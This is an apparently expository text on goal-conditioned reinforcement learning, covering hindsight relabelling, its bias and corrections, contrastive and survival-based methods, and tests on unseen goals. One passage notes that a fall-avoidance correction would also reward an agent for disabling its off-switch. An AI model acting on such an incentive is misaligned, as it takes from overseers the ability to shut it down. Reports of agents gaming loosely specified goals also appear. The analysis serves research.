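Suppose an agent in the eight-square maze starts at A1 with the command C1. It goes north twice and then east, and the episode ends at B3. In the simplest version of HER, the hindsight goal is the final state:

| Move | Reward for C1 (stored first) | Reward for B3 (stored again) |
|---|---|---|
| A1 to A2 | −1 | −1 |
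| A2 to A3 | −1 | −1 |
| A3 to B3 | −1 | 0 |

Only the second column of rewards varies. The agent can stay at B3 by bumping into the northern edge, so with γ = 0.9 the three moves have returns of −1.9, −1 and 0 for the goal B3. An agent that never reached B3 would get −10. The network now has evidence about how to reach B3 from three squares, and some of what it learns can carry over to nearby goals. As the agent improves, it reaches more difficult places, so the hindsight goals get harder without a planned curriculum.

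The learning algorithm has to be off-policy, because the agent chose these moves while trying to reach C1 and might have chosen others if its goal had been B3. An on-policy method can't use them, because it evaluates the current policy from actions that policy chose for the same goal. Q-learning can, because its update uses the value of the best next action for B3, whatever the agent actually did next.

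HER also requires a reward that the program can recompute for any goal and a way to determine which goal a state achieves. A maze or a simulator provides both.

### Pushing, sliding and lifting

The main experiments of Andrychowicz and colleagues use a simulated robot arm with seven joints and a two-fingered gripper. In *pushing*, the fingers are locked and the arm must move a box to a target on the table. In *sliding*, the target is out of reach on a long slippery table, so the arm must hit a puck with the right force to get it there. In *pick-and-place*, the target is 10 to 45 cm in the air. The learning algorithm is DDPG, an off-policy method for continuous actions in which one network estimates Q-values and another learns to output the action with the highest estimate.

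In results averaged over five training runs, DDPG alone solved none of the three tasks. Adding a bonus for visiting unfamiliar states led to some progress on sliding but none on the other two. With HER, the arm solved all three almost perfectly. For pick-and-place, half of the training episodes began with the box already in the gripper to help the arm learn. The experimenters later found that this was unnecessary if some of the targets were on the table.

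The tests were fairly lenient. In pushing and pick-and-place, an episode counted as a success if the 5 cm wide box ended within 7 cm of the target, so the whole box could lie to one side of it. The limit for sliding was 20 cm. But an arm that ignored its goal would have failed most of the time. The sliding targets came from a square 60 cm across, and a puck that always stopped in the middle of that square would succeed about 35% of the time. The equivalent figure for pushing is about 17%. Near-perfect scores are therefore good evidence that these agents change their behavior when given a new goal. They are weaker evidence about unfamiliar goals, because the test targets came from the same area as the training targets.

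The goal specifies only the object's three position coordinates. The arm learned a mixture of pushing and rolling the box, which makes sense because the side it lands on doesn't affect the reward. If the box ends up on its side with the gripper pressed against it, relabelling records only the box's position as the hindsight goal, so the network gets no practice at producing a particular orientation. A user who cares about orientation would have to add it to the goal and train again.

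Andrychowicz and colleagues also trained agents on the same goal in every episode. DDPG with HER still performed much better than DDPG alone. More surprisingly, agents with HER learned faster when the goals varied than when there was only one. The paper recommends training on many goals even when only one matters, so training efficiently for one goal may also produce an agent that people can direct to others.

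### Shaped rewards and the choice of hindsight goals

An alternative to HER is a *shaped* reward, which gives partial credit for getting closer to the goal. Andrychowicz and colleagues tried rewards based on the object's distance from the target, and others based on how much each move reduced that distance. None of these rewards led to success on any of the tasks, with or without HER.

"Hindsight Experience Replay" suggests two reasons for the poor results with shaped rewards. First, a shaped reward differs from the success condition, so the agent optimises something else. Second, it punishes clumsy attempts. If an arm knocks a box from 10 cm away to 14 cm away, a penalty equal to the squared distance almost doubles, whereas the yes-or-no reward is −1 in both places. Some of the agents learned not to touch the box. This result covers only simple formulas that are not tailored to the task.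 Other researchers had succeeded with elaborate ones, such as a cost function with five carefully weighted terms for stacking one brick on another.

Even the choice between two yes-or-no rewards can affect results. Yang and colleagues, whose exploration method SUN also relies on HER for its successful examples, got worse results when the agent received −1 at each step until it reached the goal than when it received a reward for being there.

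The choice of hindsight goals turned out to be important too. The experimenters compared four strategies:

- *final* uses the goal achieved at the end of the episode;
- *future* draws k states at random from later in the same episode;
- *episode* draws k states from anywhere in the same episode;
- *random* draws k states from everything the agent has encountered in training.

All strategies except *random* solved pushing and pick-and-place almost perfectly. Only *future* solved sliding almost perfectly, and it worked best with k equal to 4 or 8. In the maze episode, *future* can relabel the first move with A2, A3 or B3, so a single move becomes an example of both short and long trips. It never pairs a move with a place the agent has already left.

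Raising k above 8 made the results worse. The share of stored moves with hindsight goals rises from 80% at k = 4 to 94% at k = 16, which leaves few examples of the goals that users will command.

### From the simulator to a physical arm

Andrychowicz and colleagues then ran the pick-and-place policy on a physical arm of the same model, with no further training. A separate network estimated the box's position from camera images. The arm succeeded in 2 of 5 trials. The policy had been trained on exact positions in simulation and did not handle small errors in the network's estimates well. After retraining in simulation with random errors of about 1 cm added to the observations, it succeeded in 5 of 5.

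The explanation is plausible, but ten trials are very few. If the added noise had made no difference and seven of the ten trials were going to succeed anyway, there would still be a one-in-twelve chance that all five later trials succeeded. The result does show that an agent trained entirely in simulation with a binary reward can achieve a commanded goal on real hardware.

### Three notions of success in one paper

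The word "success" has three meanings in these experiments, and they match the three objectives that Modirshanechi and colleagues distinguish:

| Where it applies | What counts | Closest objective |
|---|---|---|
| Training reward | every step at the goal | persistent |
| Tests on the arm tasks | being at the goal when the episode ends | exact timing |
| Tests on bit-flipping | being at the goal on any step | opportunity window |

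The training reward closely approximates the persistent objective with no time limit. DDPG applied the usual discount factor even to the last step of an episode, so it estimated values as if the episode would continue.

In bit-flipping, every action flips a bit, so an agent that has reached the target must leave it on the next step. After 40 flips, the row always differs from the starting row in an even number of bits, but half of all targets differ from the starting row in an odd number. A perfect agent would therefore score 100% if success on any step counts, but 50% if only the final step counts.

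For the arm, judging at the end is the stricter test, because an object that slides through the target doesn't pass. The training reward also favours stopping there, so it mostly agrees with the test. But we can't tell from the paper's results which of the three an agent is "really" after, because all three concern the same target, and the agents trained on one and passed a test based on another.

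### Hindsight bias

Relabelling can make an agent overestimate its chance of reaching a goal when the outcome depends on luck. Suppose the agent takes an action 100 times when commanded to reach g. It reaches g 10 times and falls into a pit 90 times, and the episode ends either way. HER with the *final* strategy stores each attempt again, labelled with the place where it ended. Ten of these copies are labelled g, and all ten are successes. The other 90 are labelled "pit", so they add no failures to the data about g.

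| Records with the goal g | Successes | Total | Apparent chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original attempts | 10 | 100 | 10% |
| Relabelled copies | 10 | 10 | 100% |
| Both together | 20 | 110 | 18% |

With eight copies of each attempt instead of one, the apparent chance would rise to 90 in 180, or 50%.

The error can change what the agent does. Suppose there is also a safe route that takes 20 steps, and the reward is 1 on first arrival. With γ = 0.9, the safe route has a value of 0.9¹⁹, or about 0.14. That is better than a 10% chance of arriving in one step, but the agent estimates that chance at 18%, so it chooses the risky option.

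*USHER* (Schramm, Granados and colleagues, 2022) describes a survivorship bias in hindsight relabelling. Relabelling is possible because the commanded goal does not affect how the world responds to an action. But the program picks a hindsight goal after seeing the outcome, so lucky outcomes are bound to be overrepresented among records with the label g.

*Unbiased Methods for Multi-Goal RL* (Blier and Ollivier, 2021) proves that HER can overrate an action for every goal and every starting state at once. The proof takes any finite environment and adds an action that sends the agent to a random state and freezes it there. In the eight-square maze, this action has a 1 in 8 chance of landing on C1, so under the persistent objective it is worth 0.125, compared with 0.73 for walking there from A1. But in every relabelled copy, the random jump takes the agent straight to the goal and keeps it there,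 which would be worth 1. In the paper's experiments, HER learned to choose the jump every time.

They also proved that HER is unbiased if the environment is deterministic and every target is reachable from every start, in the sense that the correct Q-values are stable under its updates on average. Without randomness, an action that once led to g will do so again. Many simulated robot tasks meet these conditions, which helps to explain why HER did so well on them.

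The bias makes the agent take bad risks on the way to g, though g is still its target. For a user, this may be worse than an agent that goes to the wrong place, because the agent seems to be doing what it was told until one of those risks turns out badly.

### Proposed corrections

Researchers noticed HER's bias early. *Multi-Goal Reinforcement Learning* (2018), a technical report, turned the arm tasks into a public benchmark, added tasks for a simulated robot hand, and listed open research problems. OpenAI's announcement of the benchmark, *Ingredients for robotics research*, included an unbiased version of HER in that list.

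In *ARCHER*, Lanka and Wu (2018) argued that the problem was different. Relabelling, they said, assumes that the policy would have chosen the same action for the hindsight goal, when it probably wouldn't have. They made rewards for relabelled moves larger than those for real moves to push the policy toward those actions, and this sped up learning on two simulated manipulation tasks. But an off-policy learner doesn't need to assume that the policy would repeat the action, and where luck is the problem, larger rewards make it worse. If a relabelled success counted double in the pit example, the action's apparent value would rise from 20 in 110 to 30 in 110.

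*Bias-Reduced Hindsight Experience Replay with Virtual Goal Prioritization* (Manela and Biess, 2019) addresses a problem that HER has even without randomness. If a robot arm never touches the box it is supposed to move, the box ends where it began, so the hindsight goal is satisfied at every step and HER rewards whatever the arm was doing. The paper's filter drops a relabelled move if its goal was already met before the move.

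The experiments tested the filter on three simulated tasks in which a hand or an arm has to pick up a ball and throw it at a target. Ordinary hindsight experience replay (HER) had a success rate near zero. The filter improved the results on all three tasks, and choosing more informative hindsight goals improved them further. The agents trained without the filter mostly had higher Q-values despite doing worse, so their Q-values were overestimates.

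This doesn't contradict Blier and Ollivier's proof, because the dropped records are accurate. Waving an arm in the air does keep a box where it is. But there are many such records, and a network that fits them may apply the same behaviour to goals that are not yet met. The filter also removes the relabelled examples of keeping an object at its target, so it suits throwing better than holding something in place.

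After each move, Blier and Ollivier's algorithm δ-DQN raises the value of the goal the agent is currently achieving, instead of using hindsight goals chosen from later in the episode. It then passes values back from state to state using a goal drawn independently of the outcome, so lucky outcomes get no extra weight. The method is unbiased. It learned in the environment with the freezing jump, where HER failed, and it learned to move an arm's tip to a given point. But it failed on the pushing task, which HER solves, partly because its updates are much noisier.

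Schramm and colleagues kept the hindsight goals and reweighted the records. In the pit example, the chance of ending at g is 10% before the action and 100% once the agent has landed there, so relabelled copies show that outcome ten times too often. Giving each copy a tenth of the weight isn't enough, because the copies labelled g include no falls into the pit, and reweighting can't add the missing records. The algorithm therefore mixes in goals drawn at random, regardless of the outcome.

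Suppose that half of the records about g come from each source. Then 55% of them end at g (half of 10% plus half of 100%), and 45% end in the pit. The paper's formula weights records that end at g by about 0.18 and those that end in the pit by 2. The weighted shares are 0.55 × 0.18 ≈ 0.10 and 0.45 × 2 = 0.90, which match the true probabilities. A real agent isn't given the probabilities in the formula, so a second output of the network has to learn them.

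In a simulated driving task, the agent trained with hindsight experience replay (HER) ran a red light, while the USHER agent waited for it to change. When a mobile robot had to throw a ball with a 50% chance of wind, USHER succeeded 75% of the time and HER 55%. The two did equally well on deterministic arm tasks. In another simulation, a wheeled robot could take a short route that was sometimes blocked. HER kept ramming the obstacle and succeeded about half the time, while USHER hit it once, went around it, and succeeded nearly always. On the physical robot, USHER succeeded in 6 of 10 trials and HER in 4 of 10, which is too few trials to show which is better.

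USHER needs about 2.5 times as many network evaluations as HER. Its correction is also only partial in practice, because extreme weights make learning noisy and Schramm and colleagues therefore limit them. The best performance came from a range of about 0.77 to 1.3, which excludes the weights of 0.18 and 2 that the pit example needs. They also report an error in an earlier correction by other researchers, whose proof assumed that the next state is independent of the hindsight goal, when relabelling makes them dependent.

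### Relabelling in 2025 and 2026

Recent work has mostly tried to learn more from each episode. Lei and colleagues argue that relabelling alone leaves much of the collected experience unused. Their method, goal-conditioned hindsight regularization, keeps HER and adds two terms to the policy's training objective. The first trains the policy to imitate the recorded action when given the hindsight goal. For the second, the algorithm takes several goals that the agent passed through in an episode, computes what an older copy of the policy would do for each, and pulls the policy for the original goal toward a mixture of those actions.

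The second term is based on the idea that places the agent can already reach are often on the way to places it can't. In the failed maze episode, the agent was commanded to reach C1 and passed through A2, A3 and B3. From A1, the routes to all four cells begin with a move north. Imitation can't help here, because the agent has never reached C1. But the hint can be wrong. At A2, the way to A3 is north and the way to C1 is east, so the Q-values still have to override the mixture.

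Lei and colleagues compared success rates on four tasks from the 2018 benchmark, over five training runs:

| Task | DDPG with HER | SAC with HER | Their method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arm: reach a point | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Arm: pick-and-place | 15% | 11% | 35% |
| Arm: pushing | 10% | 9% | 61% |
| Hand: reach with the fingers | 23% | 18% | 76% |

The experimenters' own method builds on SAC, another off-policy algorithm. HER's 10% on pushing is far below the near-perfect results of 2017, most likely because the training run was much shorter. If so, the table measures how fast the methods learn rather than how good they can become. The experimenters also removed one term at a time and found the stepping-stone term more useful than the imitation term.

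They also added random errors to the arm's actions in the pushing task. Their method had the highest success rate at every noise level, while methods that rely only on imitation did badly. This is good evidence that the method is robust to such errors, but the method doesn't correct hindsight bias. Neither new term accounts for whether an action succeeded by luck, and the imitation term would train the policy to copy the gamble in the pit example.

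*Autonomous Learning From Success and Failure* (2025) addresses a related gap in methods that only imitate relabelled episodes by adding negative feedback about the original goal. Without that feedback, an agent that aims for g and ends up far away learns how to reach the place where it ended up, but not that its actions were wrong for g. HER already provides some negative feedback because it stores the original attempt as well as the relabelled copies.

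Relabelling is less useful when goals are many and varied. In Matthews and colleagues' tests on the game Craftax, HER clearly improved a standard Q-learning agent in the simple version, which has 136 goals, and the improved agent beat LEO. In the full game, which has 512 goals, HER helped only marginally, presumably because an agent learns little about rare and difficult goals from a handful of hindsight goals per episode. When a simulated four-legged robot had to reach goal positions in a maze, HER did about as well as LEO in the larger maze and worse in the smaller one.

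*Preliminary Tests of the Anticipatory Classifier System with Hindsight Experience Replay* (Unold and Franczyk, 2026) added relabelling to a system that learns readable if-then rules rather than training a neural network, and used it only after failed attempts. With relabelling, the system learned faster in a maze and on a grid of slippery ice, but needed more computation and many more rules.

Other researchers have used goals written in language instead of positions. *Learning from Hindsight for VLA Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes a method for robot policies that take camera images and a written instruction. When the robot fails at a task, the method relabels the attempt with a task that the robot did accomplish, in the hope that progress on that task will carry over to the original one. *Off-Context GRPO* (2026) describes similar relabelling for language-model agents, in which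 a program rewrites the goal of a failed attempt at a multi-step task.

A relabelled goal can concern the agent's trajectory instead of a state. *Path-level Hindsight Instructions for Semantic Exploration in Vision-Language Navigation* (2026) gives each navigation episode a new instruction that describes the route the agent took. An instruction such as "go through the kitchen and stop at the stairs" is a history-domain goal, because the agent's position at the stairs doesn't show whether it came through the kitchen. HER's goals concern states only because its achieved-goal mapping m takes a single state as input. With a mapping that takes the whole trajectory, relabelling can also train an agent to follow a route.

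## Simulation experiments with agents that learn reachability and distance

Hindsight experience replay gives a recorded transition a new goal, but the program still has to compute a reward for that goal. Other methods need no reward, because a recorded trajectory shows which states followed an action and how many steps later. A network can learn from this to predict how likely the agent is to be at a target state later, or how long it will take to get there. The agent can then choose the action with the highest predicted probability or the shortest predicted time.

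### Contrastive reinforcement learning

Eysenbach, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *Contrastive Learning as Goal-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning*, turned goal-reaching into a classification problem. The program builds its training examples as follows:

1. Draw a state s, and the action a that the agent took there, from the stored trajectories.
2. Draw a later state from the same trajectory as the *positive* example. The number of steps ahead is random, and each further step is less likely by a factor of γ. With γ = 0.9, the program picks the next state 10% of the time, the one after it 9%, then 8.1%, and so on.
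3. Draw later states from randomly chosen points in the data as *negative* examples.

As in a two-stream UVFA, the score f(s, a, g) is the dot product of two embeddings, φ(s, a) for the state and action and ψ(g) for the candidate state. The function σ(f) = 1/(1 + e^(−f)) converts the score into an estimated probability that the pair is a positive one. For a positive g⁺ and a negative g⁻, the loss is

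loss = −log σ(f(s, a, g⁺)) − log(1 − σ(f(s, a, g⁻)))

Even the best classifier makes mistakes, because the same state can be both a positive and a negative example. Suppose the agent is at A2 in the eight-square maze, and the program draws 100 positives and 100 negatives for each of two moves. C1 makes up 12% of the negatives.

| Move at A2 | C1 among positives | C1 among negatives | Best σ(f) | e^f | Score f |
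|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| East | 24 | 12 | 2/3 | 2 | 0.69 |
| North | 6 | 12 | 1/3 | 0.5 | −0.69 |

For the move east, the part of the loss that involves C1 is −24 log σ(f) − 12 log(1 − σ(f)). It equals 25.0 when f is 0 and falls to its minimum of 22.9 when σ(f) = 24/36. At that point e^f is 2, because C1 is twice as common after a move east as it is in the data overall. In general, the best score satisfies

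e^f(s, a, g) = p(g | s, a) / p(g)

Here p(g | s, a) is the probability that a later state, drawn as in step 2, is g, and p(g) is the share of g among the negatives. Multiplying e^f by 0.12 gives the 24% and the 6%.

Because the program picks the state t steps ahead with probability (1 − γ)γ^(t−1), p(g | s, a) is the agent's score on the persistent objective. A classifier trained without rewards has therefore learned, up to the factor p(g), the Q-function of an agent that earns 1 − γ for every step at g. This factor is the same for every action, so it doesn't affect which action is best. A separate policy network learns to output actions with high scores for goals drawn at random from the data. Eysenbach and colleagues suggest that hindsight relabelling, which researchers usually treat as an addition to a learning algorithm, can be a learning algorithm by itself.

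The target g is a single state, and the comparison does not include the route to it. But p(g | s, a) depends on the trajectory. It is lower for an agent that reaches g late or soon leaves than for one that arrives early and stays. Contrastive learning thus combines a state-domain target with a history-dependent metric, as the methods with explicit rewards do, but no engineer has to write the predicate f_g for training. The designer still chooses γ and which part of the state counts as the goal, but the target concerns states because the program draws its positive examples one state at a time.

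The probability also depends on how the agent behaved while collecting the data. The stored episodes had many different commands, so the score describes an agent that takes action a and then acts as if following a mixture of those commands. An agent committed to C1 could do much better than 24%. Eysenbach and colleagues had to add a step that discards some training examples before they could prove that the method converges.

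Contrastive learning avoids hindsight bias. In the earlier pit case, the positive examples for the risky action would include both the pit and g, in the right proportions. This works only if the data includes states from after the fall, but in many simulations a fall ends the episode.

### Networks with up to 1,024 layers

Reinforcement learning from low-dimensional states usually relies on networks of two to five layers. In *1000 Layer Networks for Self-Supervised RL*, Wang, Bortkiewicz and colleagues (2025) made the networks for contrastive learning much deeper. They trained their classifier with a multiple-choice version of the same loss, in which it has to pick the true later state out of a batch of candidates. Three standard components kept training stable: shortcut connections between blocks of layers, normalisation of each layer's outputs, and a smooth activation function called Swish.

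They tested the agents on simulated tasks with a robot arm, a four-legged "ant" and a humanoid. The score is the number of steps, out of 1,000, that the agent (or the object it has to move) spends near the goal:

| Task | 4 layers | 64 layers |
|---|---|---|
| Arm: push, easy version | 308 | 762 |
| Arm: pick from a bin | 38 | 219 |
| Ant: Big Maze | 61 | 441 |
| Ant: Hardest Maze | 215 | 387 |
| Ant: U4-Maze | 11 | 286 |
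| Humanoid: open floor | 13 | 649 |
| Humanoid: U-Maze | 3 | 159 |
| Humanoid: Big Maze | 0.06 | 59 |

The paper reports these gains as multiples, up to 1,051 times for the last row. That multiple is large mainly because the shallow network almost never succeeded. Even with the deep network, the agent spends only 6% of the episode at its goal.

Performance often jumped at a particular network depth. On the open floor, a humanoid controlled by a 4-layer network threw itself toward the target, while one with a 16-layer network walked there upright. In the U-Maze, where a wall separates the humanoid from its goal, it fell over trying to get round the wall with 64 layers and learned to vault over it with 256. Vaulting counts as success because the goal is specified as a position, which the humanoid can reach either way. Performance in this maze kept improving up to 1,024 layers, although training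 became unstable at that depth and the policy network had to stay at 512 layers.

Deep networks do better partly because they represent the maze better. In the U4-Maze, the ant must first move away from its goal. The 4-layer network gave high scores to places that were close to the goal in a straight line, even behind a wall, whereas the 64-layer network's scores followed the corridor. Depth also improves exploration. To separate the two effects, Wang and colleagues trained a deep and a shallow network on the same data, collected by a third network. The deep learner did much better than the shallow one when the collector was deep, but both did badly when it was shallow, so extra capacity could not make up for poor data.

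Depth did not help every method. SAC, with or without hindsight experience replay, gained nothing from more than four layers. When contrastive learning trained on a fixed dataset instead of collecting its own experience, more layers made results much worse on two of three datasets. The deep networks beat all the other methods on eight of ten tasks, but ordinary SAC learned faster at first in the two humanoid mazes and ended about level. Depth also lengthened training, from 3 hours with 4 layers to 134 hours with 1,024 in the humanoid U-Maze.

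A change that takes less compute also brings large gains. In *Three Steps at a Time*, Korniak, Dybek and colleagues (2026) gave the classifier a sequence of three actions instead of one. Averaged over 11 tasks from the same collection, time at the goal rose by 111%. They explain the gain by arguing that three actions in a row give more information than a single action about where an agent will end up. On fixed datasets, the gains came mostly from noisy data, where single actions are least informative.

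### Episodes that end in a fall

Suppose two actions both bring a humanoid to its goal within a step or two. After one, it stands there for the rest of the episode, and after the other, it falls ten steps later, which ends the episode. Nearly all the states recorded after each action are at the goal, so the classifier gives the two actions nearly the same score.

*Arrive and Survive* (Li, Duan and colleagues, 2026) traced this to a missing factor. The correct Q-value is the share of later states at g multiplied by the *survival mass* Z, the probability that a randomly timed later step comes before any failure. With γ = 0.99, Z is about 0.10 for the humanoid that falls after ten steps and almost 1 for the one that stays up. Standard contrastive learning draws positives only from the steps before the fall, as if Z were always 1, so it overestimates the value of actions that lead to early failure.

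Their method trains a small extra network to predict Z and adds log Z to the score when choosing actions, which lowers the falling humanoid's score by about 2.3. It also gives short trajectories less weight in the loss. The only extra information it needs is whether the episode ended in failure. Time at the goal increased in all 12 tasks with slippery floors, pitfalls or obstacles. It rose from 277 steps to 684 for the ant on open ground, and from 22 to 266 for the humanoid. Nearly all the improvement came from the log Z term. With the correction, 8-layer networks matched or beat 64-layer networks without it on every task compared, so some of the benefit of depth had come from compensating for a flaw in the objective.

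Li and colleagues do not discuss off-switches, but the term in their formula that trains a humanoid not to fall would also reward it for disabling an off-switch, if it had the means and had encountered the switch in training. The agent in the earlier example sits at g and has a 1% chance per step of being switched off for good. If switching off ends the episode, standard contrastive learning gives this agent the same score whether or not the switch works, because every recorded state is at g. The corrected method multiplies the value by Z, which is 0.50 with a working switch and 1 without one.

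### Temporal distances and the triangle inequality

Probabilities of later states can also serve as a measure of distance. A *temporal distance* measures how far one state is from another by how hard it is for the agent to get there. If an agent can get from A1 to A2 in one move and from A2 to C1 in three, then C1 is at most four moves from A1. This is the triangle inequality:

d(s, g) ≤ d(s, w) + d(w, g)

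A *quasimetric* is a distance that satisfies the triangle inequality for every waypoint w, is never negative, and is zero only between a state and itself. Unlike an ordinary distance, it need not be the same in both directions, so it suits a world where climbing a mountain takes longer than sliding down.

In a deterministic environment, the number of steps on the shortest route is a quasimetric. When outcomes are random there is no single number of steps, and earlier attempts to define a distance broke the triangle inequality. Myers, Zheng and colleagues (2024), in *Learning Temporal Distances*, derived one from contrastive learning. The obvious candidate is the negative of the score, log p(g) − log p(g | s), but this fails even the simplest condition. If an agent at C1 can stay there, p(C1 | C1) is 1, and with p(C1) = 0.12 the distance from C1 to itself comes out as −2.1. Rarely visited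 states also look closer than they are. Subtracting the distance from g to itself removes p(g) and fixes both problems:

d(s, g) = the minimum over policies of log [p(g | g) / p(g | s)]

Myers and colleagues prove that this *successor distance* is a quasimetric even in random environments. Their probability p counts the present step as well as later ones. If the agent can reach g with certainty in H steps and stay there, p(g | s) is γ^H, and the distance is H × (−log γ), which is proportional to the number of steps.

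In the river example with γ = 0.9, the three-step bridge gives a distance of 0.32. Jumping, which has an even chance of arriving in one step, gives 0.80, the same as a certain route of 7.6 steps. The distance to the far bank is the smaller value, 0.32. This distance depends on the discount as well as the two states, because γ determines how delay is weighed against the risk of never arriving. With a low enough γ, the jump would determine the distance.

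The triangle inequality encourages a network to combine routes that appear only separately in the data, which matters for start-goal pairs missing from the data. It doesn't guarantee good control. Wang and colleagues tried deeper networks with a quasimetric built into their structure. Depth helped on some tasks, but performance was poor in one of the ant mazes.

### Survival Reinforcement Learning

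In *Survival Reinforcement Learning*, Nguimatsia Tiofack, Le Hellard and colleagues (2026) predict when the agent will first reach the goal, using methods from survival analysis, the branch of statistics that estimates how long patients live or machines last. "Surviving" here means not having reached the goal yet, whereas in the work of Li and colleagues it means not having fallen.

For each state, action and goal, the network outputs a *hazard* h_t, the probability of arriving at step t given that the agent has not arrived before. The probability of still being on the way after t steps is then

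S_t = (1 − h₁)(1 − h₂) … (1 − h_t)

and the value of the action is the discounted time spent waiting:

Q = −(S₁ + γ S₂ + γ² S₃ + …)

In the river example with γ = 0.9, the bridge has S₁ = S₂ = 1 and S₃ = 0, so its value is −1.9. The jump has a hazard of 0.5 at the first step and 0 afterward, so every S_t is 0.5 and its value is −5. These values are the first-arrival scores of 0.81 and 0.5 on a different scale, so both measures always rank actions the same way.

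Training adjusts the hazards to maximize the probability of the recorded attempts. An attempt that reaches the target at the third step has probability (1 − h₁)(1 − h₂)h₃. An attempt that ends after 100 steps without reaching the target has probability S₁₀₀, and training still includes it because it shows that the journey takes more than 100 steps.

Yang and colleagues show that a discounted arrival value V also limits how often the agent can fail, because the probability of arriving within n steps is at least V − γ^(n+1). With γ = 0.9 and V = 0.8, the agent has at least a 76% chance of arriving within 30 steps if the network's estimate of V is right.

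Arrival alone was a poor objective for some agents. As the networks grew from 4 layers to 32, the share of episodes in which the humanoid reached its goal rose from under 40% to 100%, but it still spent almost no time there. It lunged at the target at full speed and fell over. The robot arm struck the cube so hard that the cube passed through the target without stopping, like the hard push in the earlier theoretical example. The proof by Modirshanechi and colleagues that arriving and staying require the same policy doesn't apply here, because the humanoid's goal specifies only a position, which it can occupy while standing or falling.

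The remedy was to count an arrival only if the agent matches the goal for k steps in a row. With k = 32, the humanoid slowed down as it approached, and its probability of leaving the goal fell from nearly 1 to 0.43. "Within reach of g for 32 consecutive steps" is a history-domain goal because it cannot be judged from a single position. The command is still one position, but success in training now depends on several consecutive steps of the trajectory.

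With 32 layers, the method clearly beat 64-layer contrastive learning on 7 of 12 tasks. In most of the ant mazes, it spent about 800 of 1,000 steps at the goal, two to four times as many as the contrastive agents. When the researchers quadrupled the size of one maze and trained both methods again, the method still succeeded more than 80% of the time, while contrastive learning succeeded less than 30% of the time. The method made little progress on the harder pushing task because the arm rarely touched the cube while exploring.

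### Learning arrival and staying together

*ChronoSRL* (Bohlinger and Peters, 2026) combines a temporal distance with separate predictions of arriving at a goal and staying there. It trains the distance between the embeddings of a state-action pair and a goal to equal −τ log γ, where τ is the number of steps the agent took to reach the goal. For goals that the agent didn't reach and goals from other trajectories, the learned distance must correspond to at least about 1,000 steps. Two outputs use the same embeddings to predict, for each step, the hazard of arriving at the goal and the probability of being there.

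In one ant maze, the ranking of positions by learned distance closely matched their ranking by the ant's real travel times (a rank correlation of 0.93), but a policy trained only to reduce the distance learned nothing. The distance is trained only on successful trips, so it is the same for an action that reaches g in one step 10% of the time as for one that always does. Myers and colleagues' distance includes the failures, while here the hazard output accounts for them separately. Without the output for staying, the humanoid again overshot and fell, and spent about 40% less time at the goal.

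With these changes, very deep networks were mostly unnecessary. In all four ant mazes, a 4-layer version learned faster than contrastive learning or Survival Reinforcement Learning did at any depth up to 64, and its runs took about a fifth as long as those of a 64-layer baseline. Using 64 layers still clearly helped only in the humanoid U-Maze. All the methods had 100 million steps of experience, fewer than Wang and colleagues used for the hardest mazes. On the arm tasks, both ChronoSRL and Survival Reinforcement Learning failed where contrastive learning worked. This conflicts with the near-optimal score that Nguimatsia Tiofack and colleagues report for the easier pushing task.

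Bohlinger and Peters also simulated a commercial four-legged robot, the Unitree Go2, with target velocities as goals. Contrastive agents learned to fall in the commanded direction, which briefly produces roughly the right velocity, and their episodes ended within about 40 steps. Agents trained with ChronoSRL kept walking, with an error of 0.1 to 0.2 metres per second in forward speed. A standard method was more precise, with an error of 0.07, but it used a hand-written reward, which ChronoSRL does not need.

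The robot learned to reach a commanded position and heading by walking backward, which the goal did not rule out. To discourage this, the researchers counted each step of unwanted movement as more than one step of travel time, so two trips of equal length to the same place could have different values. On a task that required climbing onto a box, the same penalty kept the robot from climbing more than a few centimetres. After the researchers removed it, the robot climbed the box backward.

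## Benchmark tests of goals not seen in training

In most of the experiments so far, the test goals came from the same area as the training goals. Success on these goals shows only that an agent can reach goals much like the ones it practised. A goal can be new in several other ways, and some are far harder than others.

### Six kinds of unseen goal

| What is new | Example |
|---|---|
| A point inside the trained range | An arm has practised pushing a box to hundreds of spots all over a table. The command is a spot between them. |
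| A point outside the range | All the practice targets were on the right half of the table. The command is a spot on the left half. |
| A pairing of start and goal | The records from the eight-square maze include trips from A1 to B2 and from B2 to C1, but none from A1 to C1. The agent is at A1 and the command is C1. |
| A greater distance | The agent has practised every trip of one or two moves. The command is a square four moves away. |
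| A combination of object positions | A red cube and a blue cube have each been all over the table, but never one on top of the other. The command is red on blue. |
| An environment | Someone moves the wall from B1 to B2. The command is still C1. |

The third kind requires *stitching*, which means reaching a goal by joining parts of different training trajectories when no single trajectory covers the whole route. A test of stitching is often also a test of distance. For example, the trip from A1 to C1 is longer than either recorded trip.

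In the pairing and distance examples, the agent has already encountered the goal state in training. A goal outside the training range may be a state it has never visited. Moving the wall makes values that were correct in training wrong. With the wall at B2, the best route from A1 to C1 is two moves east, and the old route is blocked.

### Inside and outside the demonstrated range

Schaul and colleagues (2015) found that their network gave useful values for held-out goals scattered among the training goals, but did much worse when all the test goals were in a separate room. *Bilinear Flow Policy* (Jung, Sangeetha and colleagues, 2026) measured a similar contrast in robot manipulation. Its policies take a goal as input, such as a target position, and learn to imitate a demonstrator's actions without a reward or value function.

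In one simulated task, an arm pushes an object to a target. The target's sideways coordinate was always between 0 and 30 cm in the demonstrations, but the tests also included targets between −30 and 0 cm. A standard imitation policy that used camera images succeeded 91% of the time inside the demonstrated range and 30% outside it, averaged over seven task settings.

The bilinear policy represents a new goal as a demonstrated goal plus a difference. For a target at −10 cm, it might retrieve a demonstration with a target at 5 cm, called the *anchor*, and use the difference of −15 cm. The anchor and the difference both occur in the data, since many pairs of demonstrated targets are 15 cm apart, but their combination does not.

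The network turns the difference into one list of numbers and the anchor into another, then takes their dot product. Suppose the right action is to push the object as far as the target's coordinate. For a difference of −15 and an anchor of 5, the lists could be (1, −15) and (5, 1), which give 1 × 5 + (−15) × 1 = −10. Training can fit both lists because it includes each difference and each anchor in other combinations. An ordinary network that receives the anchor and the difference together isn't constrained to combine them this way, and may output anything for a combination missing from training. Using the dot product is the same idea as filling in a table of values from short embeddings, with anchors as rows and differences as columns.

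| Policy, from camera images | Inside the range | Outside the range |
|---|---|---|
| Standard imitation | 91% | 30% |
| With a built-in rule about geometry | 96% | 42% |
| Earlier bilinear method | 96% | 58% |
| Bilinear Flow Policy | 97% | 79% |

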